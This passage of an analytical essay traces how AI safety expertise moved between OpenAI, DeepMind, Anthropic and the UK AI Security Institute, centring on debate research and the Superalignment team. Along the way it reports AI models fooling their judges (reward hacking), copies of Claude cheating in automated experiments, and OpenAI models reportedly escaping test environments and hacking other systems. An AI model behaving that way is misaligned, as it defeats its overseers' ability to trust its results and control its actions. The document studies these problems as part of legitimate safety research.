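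The letter also credits Anthropic with publishing alignment research, bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work, which makes it more persuasive than a simple denunciation. But Zarkesh arrived more than three years after the founding, so the account of the early strategy is second-hand, and the letter does not estimate how much slower progress would have been without Anthropic.

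Other former employees describe similar pressures. Vendrov remembers that by November 2022 the company was pursuing uses such as automated customer support, because revenue would help it raise money, train bigger models and do more research. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who gave up his equity to leave, told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (reported in Mills 2026, *Scoop*). People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, but these three describe the same commercial logic even though they disagree with the company about different things.

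None of them shows that know-how from OpenAI caused the acceleration. If the founders had stayed, they would presumably have continued building larger models there, and rivals could already read the scaling laws and GPT-3 papers that OpenAI published in 2020. The move added another company that could train such models and needed to keep improving them to survive. I expect this mattered more than any technique the founders remembered.

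A safety institute that hired the same people would not add another competitor.

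## Geoffrey Irving and the debate method at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK institute

Geoffrey Irving co-authored OpenAI's 2019 paper on RLHF for language models. According to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*, he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of UK AISI, a safety institute. He worked on debate, a method he had helped to invent, at all three organizations. Because few people work on debate, its papers show fairly well who else took it up and whether they continued after he left.

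### How debate works

RLHF needs people who can tell good answers from bad ones. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods for helping people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, before a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, and both learn by playing repeatedly. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this held in a given setting.

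In one of their examples, two models debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the last point in dispute, rather than compare every destination.

Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, gives some reason to think that debate could help a weak judge settle much harder questions than it could alone. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are easy to solve, but one who sees a proposed answer can also handle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles. If two perfect players debate, the same judge can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable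 amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes up to one million, when there are 78,498. Bob asks how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then has to split that half in two and give a figure for each part, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. The general result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the paper presents it as an analogy.

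The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs could see the whole digit, and one argued for the true answer while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The programs had to show each pixel accurately but could choose pixels that would mislead the judge.

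| Pixels the judge saw | Accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its answer | Debate, liar names its answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The main result is a rise in the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but part of it comes from making the judge's task easier. Once the liar has named a digit, the judge chooses between two digits instead of ten. The rules partly offset this by giving the liar the win if any of the nine false digits would have fooled the judge. When the judge still had to choose among all ten, accuracy rose only to 74.4%. The debaters were search programs that planned each move by simulating the rest of the game, so they did not learn anything.

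### The problem that OpenAI's staff found

OpenAI's work on debate continued without Irving. In February 2020 Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano published a progress report that added cross-examination, in which one debater questions the other. That December, Barnes described a serious weakness in debate, now known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice claims that some enormous number is prime. Bob can run a quick test that proves it is not, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these statements is false, but Bob cannot tell which, so he cannot show where her argument fails. The problem did not arise in the 2018 theory because it assumed unlimited computing power, which would let Bob search every range.

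Barnes did not co-write the 2018 paper, so at least one more person at OpenAI had learned enough about debate to find a major flaw in it. But she could have learned it from Christiano, who was still there, as easily as from Irving. Other OpenAI staff reported in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries, a method that is roughly a debate that stops after one reply.

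### Sparrow and a new theory at DeepMind

When Irving arrived, DeepMind researchers were already working on scalable oversight, though they favoured a different method from debate. In 2018 Jan Leike and others there had proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge the work of more capable ones.

One of Irving's projects at DeepMind was Sparrow, a chatbot that answered questions with the help of Google searches. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice, then asked people to try to make the chatbot break one rule at a time. After training with RLHF, it broke the rule in 8% of these conversations. When it cited evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time.

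Glaese and colleagues wrote that they had chosen dialogue for Sparrow partly to "build experience and infrastructure" for using it to supervise AI. They described debate as the adversarial form of supervision through dialogue, though Sparrow itself did not debate. To show why supervision might need discussion, they printed their own exchange about whether one of Sparrow's replies was acceptable. One person made a mistake, another corrected it, and a third noticed a flaw that both had missed. Irving was one of the project's three supervisors, and none of his 33 co-authors had worked on the 2018 paper.

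DeepMind also produced a new version of the theory. In the 2018 version, the honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that the honest debater can win with not much more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Roughly, one model writes out its reasoning step by step, the other identifies a step as wrong, and a person judges only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. If a model drafted a long contract, a person would need to read only a small, fixed number of sentences. The theory also allows for people who do not always give the same answer to the same question.

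Brown-Cohen and colleagues state an important limit. The models must be able to write out reasoning that people could check in full if they had enough time. Alice's claim about the enormous number doesn't meet this condition, because nobody could check every range, and an answer that a model reaches by something like intuition may not meet it either.

Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras did not co-write the earlier debate papers that theirs builds on, so Irving seems to have brought two more people into debate research at DeepMind. Both have kept working on it.

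### DeepMind's experiments after he left

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023. The following July, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reported tests at DeepMind that covered nine kinds of task and used about five million calls to language models. In each debate, two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for opposite answers, usually for three rounds, before another model chose between them. In some tasks the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see, while in others everyone had the same information.

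The table compares judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when they answered alone. It leaves out one task that used images, where debate made no clear difference.

| Judge | Debaters could see a hidden article | Everyone had the same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
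| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate consistently beat "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. But consultancy was a weak baseline, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference, which is a bad sign for a method that relies on debaters answering each other's rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues called the results weakly promising, and pointed out that none of the models had been trained to debate or judge debates.

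Brown-Cohen was the only one of the 11 authors who had also worked on the doubly-efficient debate paper. The group does not thank Irving, though some of them may have discussed debate with him while he was at DeepMind. They adapted their prompts from a paper by Akbir Khan and others outside the company, and thank Khan and several researchers who had run debate experiments at New York University. They also needed private messages to learn two details of Khan's experiments, including that the correct answer always came first in some of them. As with the lasers, the published account was not quite enough, but its authors supplied the missing details when asked.

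Two years later, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model. The model solved hard mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether its answers were right. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, which tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

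Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising. With a critic, its accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and then held up much better. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate made up a little under half of the difference:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45.$$

This worked only because the team limited the length of the critiques. In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, which the judge was biased towards. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem, though it also stopped critics from explaining complicated errors. The team already knew of the bias, since the 2024 tests had used a 150-word limit as a precaution against it, but they learned how severe it was from their own training runs.

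Rory Greig, who had worked on Sparrow, was one of the four main contributors to the 2026 paper, and Brown-Cohen was another co-author. DeepMind's debate research has therefore continued for more than two and a half years without Irving, and some of the researchers had worked with him. In the patent studies, recruits still accounted for much of the use of their own ideas eight years after they moved, whereas at DeepMind, colleagues ran the main experiments after Irving had left.

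### Groups that never employed him

Other researchers had built on the published paper. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) modelled when honest debaters win and described an earlier project that used debate to train an image classifier. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at New York University found that debates between skilled people helped judges who had not read the text under discussion, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not.

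Code also spread between projects. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports experiments run with software that Samuel Arnesen had written for the New York University project. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came from a collaboration with Australia's AI Safety Institute, so a second government institute has supported debate research without hiring the method's inventor.

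Anthropic is a less independent case because Dario Amodei, its chief executive, co-wrote the 2018 paper. In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan posted an update on the company's debate research, which included training debaters with reinforcement learning. DeepMind's 2024 paper describes those results as promising. Anthropic was thus training debaters while Irving was still at DeepMind, about three years before DeepMind published its own training results.

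### Debate at the UK institute

Irving started at UK AISI in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, a post on his website, he recalls thinking that he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He had believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, which have the best models and the most computing power. He now calls this "a bad take" and attributes it partly to groupthink at the labs.

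At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Their argument needs four things to be true:

- the agent has become good at debate;
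- being good at debate means that it is mostly honest;
- it stays honest while in use;
- the company can tolerate an occasional error.

The sketch mainly lists what researchers would still have to prove, but it did bring in new people. Irving's three co-authors had not worked on OpenAI's or DeepMind's debate papers. They thank Barnes and Brown-Cohen for comments.

A month later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed an answer to the obfuscated arguments problem. In this version, Bob estimates how likely each statement is to be true instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If she has hidden the error so well that she cannot find it either, she cannot take advantage of his ignorance. The proof works only for questions where the honest side has an argument that does not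 depend on tiny differences in these probabilities.

The same team had written DeepMind's theory paper, and Brown-Cohen was still publishing from DeepMind in 2026. So Irving's move turned a project within one company into a joint project more than it carried the theory to the institute. The three then worked with Simon Marshall, Ilan Newman and Mario Szegedy on *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which analyses how much a human judge must check in a debate. The institute and Irving had also suggested using several judges instead of one. Hardly anyone had tried this, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested panels of different sizes and kinds.

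Irving's employers influenced what he could contribute. DeepMind could train Gemini models to debate, while the institute's main papers on debate were a safety case and mathematical work, which don't require a frontier model. His role also broadened, and by the end he was spending only about 20% of his technical advising time on alignment and the rest on most of the institute's other research.

### How much depended on Irving

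On the third question, whether a skill spreads beyond the person who moved, debate is a clearer example than RLHF at Anthropic. Irving left both OpenAI and DeepMind, and people at both continued working on debate. Debate is a much weaker example on the second question, because the method was public from the start and groups that had never employed Irving ran similar experiments, sometimes earlier.

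His arrival at DeepMind may still have mattered if it made debate a priority there. Similarly, firms in the patent studies had access to inventions for years but made little use of them until they hired the inventors. But nobody can know what DeepMind would have done without him. It already wanted a way to supervise very capable models, and debates in ordinary language became practical only when language models improved. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had tested debate with image pixels because language models could not yet argue well enough.

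One career also cannot show how often this happens. Irving is easy to follow because he publishes, has led teams and works on a method with a distinctive name. A researcher whose main skill is noticing broken training runs would leave almost no trace in the same records, even if colleagues at three employers had learned that skill from them. The papers also don't record any failed attempts to start debate research.

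### Resolution

In May 2026 Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would leave the institute "for family reasons", return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit. He planned to remain an adviser to the institute and invited experienced researchers to apply for his job.

The nonprofit launched in June as Sequent and is now called Resolution. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that it combined researchers from the institute's alignment team with Timaeus, a group that studies the theory of how neural networks learn. The founders include Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, and Alex Holness-Tofts, also from the institute, and more of the alignment team joined them. Their departure makes the institute a harder test than OpenAI or DeepMind, where experienced debate researchers stayed behind. It is too early to know the outcome, but the institute may have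 lost much of its ability to continue this work. The same team ran the institute's £30 million Alignment Project, which has closed to applications, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

Resolution treats debate as one of several approaches. It is recruiting researchers, engineers and operations staff, and hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of its launch. It plans no large training runs. In July it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). Of this, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs.

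Resolution said in its launch post that people learn through "long experience and intensive mentorship" which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. But it does not currently plan to hire people who still need much mentoring. It expects to recruit experienced researchers, and acknowledges that this could worsen the shortage of them elsewhere.

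## The break-up of OpenAI's Superalignment team and the hiring that followed

When Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI and then DeepMind, colleagues at both companies continued the research on debate. OpenAI's Superalignment team is a harder test of what know-how an organisation keeps when researchers leave, because both of the team's leaders resigned in the same week of May 2024 and the company then dissolved the team.

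### The plan

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years and promised the work 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

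The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Before relying on this system, the researchers would need better ways to supervise it and to search its behaviour and internal workings for problems. They also planned to train some models to misbehave and check whether their methods caught them. Other staff continued to work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT.

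### Weak-to-strong generalisation

People supervising a superhuman AI would be less capable than the system they were training. No such system existed in 2023, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They did three things:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong.
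2. They trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

A large model that simply imitated its teacher would learn the teacher's mistakes. But it may already know a lot about the task from its earlier training, in which case even faulty labels could be enough to draw that knowledge out. Burns and colleagues measured this with the performance gap recovered (PGR):

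$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large model gets 75% when trained on the small model's labels and 90% when trained on correct answers. The PGR is $(75 - 60)/(90 - 60) = 0.5$. It would be 0 if the large model trained on the small model's labels did no better than the small model, and 1 if it did as well as when trained on correct answers.

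On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised it. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the weaker model's labels. On the task closest to RLHF, predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, stronger models usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

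None of the methods in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" worked on every task, and the paper warned that the real problem, supervising superhuman models, could be harder. GPT-4 had learned from text written by people who could already do these tasks, whereas nobody can write examples of superhuman work. A future model might also be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's errors.

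Other researchers could study the problem without joining OpenAI. The company released code, the method works with any pair of models, and Burns and Izmailov explained it at a public event OpenAI held online. The research group EleutherAI tried several variations, and only one, a version of the confidence method, showed possible signs of consistent improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) added a mathematical account of how much a weak teacher's errors limit the student. But outsiders did not have the GPT-4 models or the private ChatGPT data.

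### How the team ended

Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work and reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. One of them said OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%. Managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips, and its more ambitious ideas stalled.

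Five of the sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. Another said it had been a problem from the start. Sutskever never returned to work, and the sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

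These sources were anonymous and may have had grievances, but Leike's public account matches theirs. If the accounts are right, the team lost its budget and influence while it still had nearly all its know-how, so hiring more experts would not have solved the problem.

### Where the researchers went

The weak-to-strong paper had twelve authors, including Leike and Sutskever. Public records show what nine of them did next:

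| Author | What followed |
|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Joined Anthropic in May 2024 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Founded his own AI company |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Left OpenAI by August 2024 and later co-wrote a paper at Anthropic |
| Pavel Izmailov | Listed work on scalable oversight at Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | Left OpenAI by August 2024 |
| Jeffrey Wu | Left OpenAI by August 2024 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Left OpenAI by May 2024 |
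| Bowen Baker | Still publishing from OpenAI in March 2025 |
| Leo Gao | Still publishing from OpenAI in March 2025 |

Gizmodo reported that William Saunders, another member of the team, had also left. Researchers outside the team left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". Unlike Anthropic's founders, these researchers left one at a time, though at least three of the twelve authors later worked together or near one another at Anthropic.

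Some researchers who moved did not stay long at their new lab. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, joined Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment and hands-on technical work. Fortune (2025) reported that by February 2025 he had left for a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. His roughly six months at Anthropic gave colleagues little time to learn from him.

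### Leike's team at Anthropic

Leike wrote that he was joining Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission". Lazzaro (2024) reports in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. All three had been in OpenAI's 2023 plan. Leike did not list the plan's work on models' internals, but Chris Olah's group at Anthropic already specialised in that.

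Anthropic already had researchers working on scalable oversight, including debate, and Data Phoenix wrote that they were expected to report to Leike. So his arrival expanded and reorganised existing work.

In April 2026 his team combined two parts of the old plan by giving the weak-to-strong problem to automated researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days tuning four earlier methods. Their best PGR was 0.23 on a test of which chat responses people prefer. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results. They reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000. In the earlier example, a PGR of 0.97 would mean the student got about 89% of the questions right, when the most it could get was 90%.

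The best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But when the researchers used Anthropic's own training systems to try one of Claude's leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Some copies of Claude also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. The researchers disqualified these entries. In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

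Leike's research agenda therefore survived the move, and other people came to work on it. Neither Wen nor Qiu had been an author of the OpenAI paper, although Kirchner and Leike were authors of both. The move is weaker evidence on the second question, whether the knowledge could have spread through another channel. Burns and colleagues had published one of the methods used as a starting point, and OpenAI had announced its plan for an automated researcher before anyone left. As with the elite life scientists who changed institutions, people at the new employer began using work published at the old one. Leike probably contributed the experience to lead a team on the problem and a belief that it deserved one.

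### What OpenAI kept

OpenAI said it would integrate superalignment across its research, according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024). Kokotajlo partly confirmed this, telling Goldman that some remaining staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. In March 2025, for instance, Baker and Gao co-wrote a paper on using GPT-4o to check the written reasoning of a more capable OpenAI model for signs of cheating. The technique differed from weak-to-strong training but also addressed the problem of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

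OpenAI also continued to pursue the goal of automating research, in a broader form. Dataconomy reported that in early 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was "advancing work toward an automated scientist". Such a system could work on alignment or, just as easily, on making models more capable.

OpenAI ended the four-year programme, which had its own leaders and a claim on a fifth of the company's computing power. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would emphasise testing models under development much more than theories about future ones. OpenAI could have made this change of priorities even if every member of the team had stayed.

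OpenAI may still have lost some know-how by moving people to other teams. If a group's judgement consists partly of shared habits, as Collins' account of collective knowledge suggests, splitting up the group can destroy some of that judgement even if nobody resigns. In early 2026, OpenAI again disbanded a team, a group of seven that promoted its mission, and moved its members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and left the company that summer.

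### Vallone and Heidecke

In January 2026 Andrea Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic's alignment team, to work under Leike, according to The Verge. She had spent three years at OpenAI and founded its Model Policy team, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year there she led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental distress, a question she said had "almost no established precedents".

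That makes it a likely place for OpenAI to have lost know-how. The company kept its written policies and the models trained on them, but a policy may not record why the team rejected an alternative. Anthropic gained someone who had already worked through many of these cases.

Her work on rule-based rewards was much easier to replace. In this technique, an AI model checks responses against simple written rules during training, so people have fewer responses to compare. OpenAI published the method in 2024 in a paper with ten authors. At least five of them had left by August 2026, including Vallone, Achiam and Schulman, but the rules, the code and the paper remained.

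Johannes Heidecke, another of those authors, was publicly reported to be leaving in July 2026. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. OpenAI had just merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems. In a memo seen by WIRED, Chen said that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster and that this put more demands on safety staff.

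Jain already knew OpenAI's systems and people, so she had less to learn than an outsider would have. The merger may also bring safety staff closer to decisions about training. But their leader is now also responsible for research progress, which could make it harder for her to insist on a delay.

The departures continued that summer. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios also cited a report that OpenAI was reorganising its alignment teams just as its models were found to have escaped their test environments and hacked other companies' systems. The departures could explain this failure, but so could faster releases, weak test environments or more capable models.

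### Recruiting replacements

OpenAI has recruited safety staff from many of the organisations that compete for them. Glaese, who is now in charge of OpenAI's safety work, learned part of the job at DeepMind as first author of the Sparrow paper. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic and, as Head of Preparedness, took charge of work on catastrophic risks. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported the hire alongside several departures, including Vallone's, in *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. OpenAI also hired Tomek Korbak, formerly of UK AISI, and Mikita Balesni, formerly of Apollo Research, but dismissed both in October 2026.

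These recruits brought experience that OpenAI's own staff may have lacked, such as how an outside evaluator tests a model, but they did not know why OpenAI's previous teams had made particular choices. They also had to get to know OpenAI's systems and their new colleagues, and some had little time to do so before the organisation changed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, less than six months after Scandinaro's appointment. OpenAI denied this and told The Next Web that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

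OpenAI seems to have kept or replaced most of the safety know-how that people can write down, and it still had experienced researchers who could use it. It probably lost some unwritten judgement, especially in areas that depended on a few people. I think the larger loss in 2024 was a group with the authority to pursue long-term safety research when that research competed with products for computing power.

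### Paul Christiano's return

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, had led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on model evaluations at CAISI and its predecessor. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He remains an adviser to CAISI but will recuse himself there from model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI.

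Christiano's experience should help the committee notice when a safety argument is weak or a test is missing. He is unlikely to train models or read transcripts in this role, however, so he does not replace the researchers who left. He has also shown he is willing to criticise the company. When he joined, he warned that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to protect adequately against a catastrophic loss of control, according to Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears*.

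His appointment could restore some of the influence that the Superalignment team lost when Sutskever left. But that team's most damaging disputes were over access to chips, and the Foundation did not mention any power over research budgets in its announcement.

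## Google DeepMind's noncompete clauses, publication delays and departures

In 2025 journalists reported that Google DeepMind was using noncompete clauses to make some departing researchers wait up to a year before joining a competitor, and that it was delaying some of its papers. If both reports are right, DeepMind was restricting two of the main channels through which its know-how could reach other organisations. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where courts sometimes enforce noncompete clauses. Jan Leike, by contrast, resigned from OpenAI and joined Anthropic within the same month. Both companies are based in California, which bans these clauses, so OpenAI could not have used one to stop him.

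### A year's wait and a six-month embargo

Four former employees told Business Insider that noncompete clauses barred some British staff from working for a competitor for up to 12 months after they finished at Google, according to Slashdot's *Google DeepMind Has a Weapon in the AI Talent Wars*. TechSpot adds that the wait was often six months for people working on projects such as Gemini, Google's main family of models, and could be a year for senior researchers. Some spent the time on garden leave, paid but not working. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes one former employee as asking, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?"

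A year-long noncompete protects some kinds of knowledge better than others. By the time it ends, what a researcher remembers about the training settings of an unreleased model may be out of date, but their ability to recognise a broken test will be nearly as useful as before. The clause can therefore keep a trade secret from a rival until the secret no longer matters, but it only delays the rival's access to the researcher's safety judgement. That delay could still be harmful if the rival releases several models in the meantime.

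The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. The report cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one of the scientists: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The transformer is the network design behind nearly all language models, and Google researchers published it in 2017. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

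It is unclear from this reporting whether safety papers had their own rule, but the kinds of paper DeepMind reportedly held back are a reason for concern. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Finding weaknesses in models is much of what safety researchers do. DeepMind has continued to publish some safety research, including its 2026 experiments on debate, in which one model learned to fool its judge. But outsiders can't count the unpublished papers, so the published ones don't show whether DeepMind withheld other safety research.

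DeepMind was also late with its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused it of a breach of trust over the delay and asked Google to publish such reports on a set timetable, according to Fortune (2025). A product report is different from a research paper, and the delay may have had nothing to do with the new rules. OpenAI had also declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

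Some staff have also signed a promise not to criticise the company. Dozens of DeepMind employees had joined a discussion of this clause, and some had criticised it openly, according to a Washington Post report summarised in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Google says it does not apply the clause to former employees and has changed new hires' contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers want Google to change the old contracts too. Even if no court would enforce the clause, it could discourage a former employee from telling an outside evaluator where DeepMind's safety tests are weak.

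### Where DeepMind's researchers went

In August 2026 Fortune published Zeki Data's figures on these departures. Zeki, a British firm that analyses the movement of technical staff, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

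In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of these people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22. Of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These three direct competitors took 60% of the leavers, so the noncompete clauses did not stop people from joining rivals.

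The ratio of hires to departures depends on how fast a lab is hiring as well as on how many people leave. A lab that hires 1,200 people in a year and loses 100 has a ratio of 12. If it hires only 200 the next year and again loses 100, the ratio drops to 2. Fast-growing companies therefore tend to have high ratios, and Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152% a year, compared with 27% at DeepMind. Zeki may also have missed people who put little about themselves online, and someone on garden leave may still appear to work at DeepMind months after resigning.

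Zeki reported a net loss of expertise in language models and multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text), because 19.2% of leavers specialised in them but only 15.6% of joiners did. However, the two groups differed in size. If two people joined for every one who left, DeepMind recruited about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost and ended up with more of them, though the new ones may have been less experienced.

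Zeki gave no separate figures for safety staff, and nobody else seems to have published any for DeepMind. So it is unclear whether DeepMind's safety researchers left at the same rate as their colleagues, or were even more likely to choose Anthropic. The closest equivalent is Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of how many people at OpenAI worked on long-term safety in 2024.

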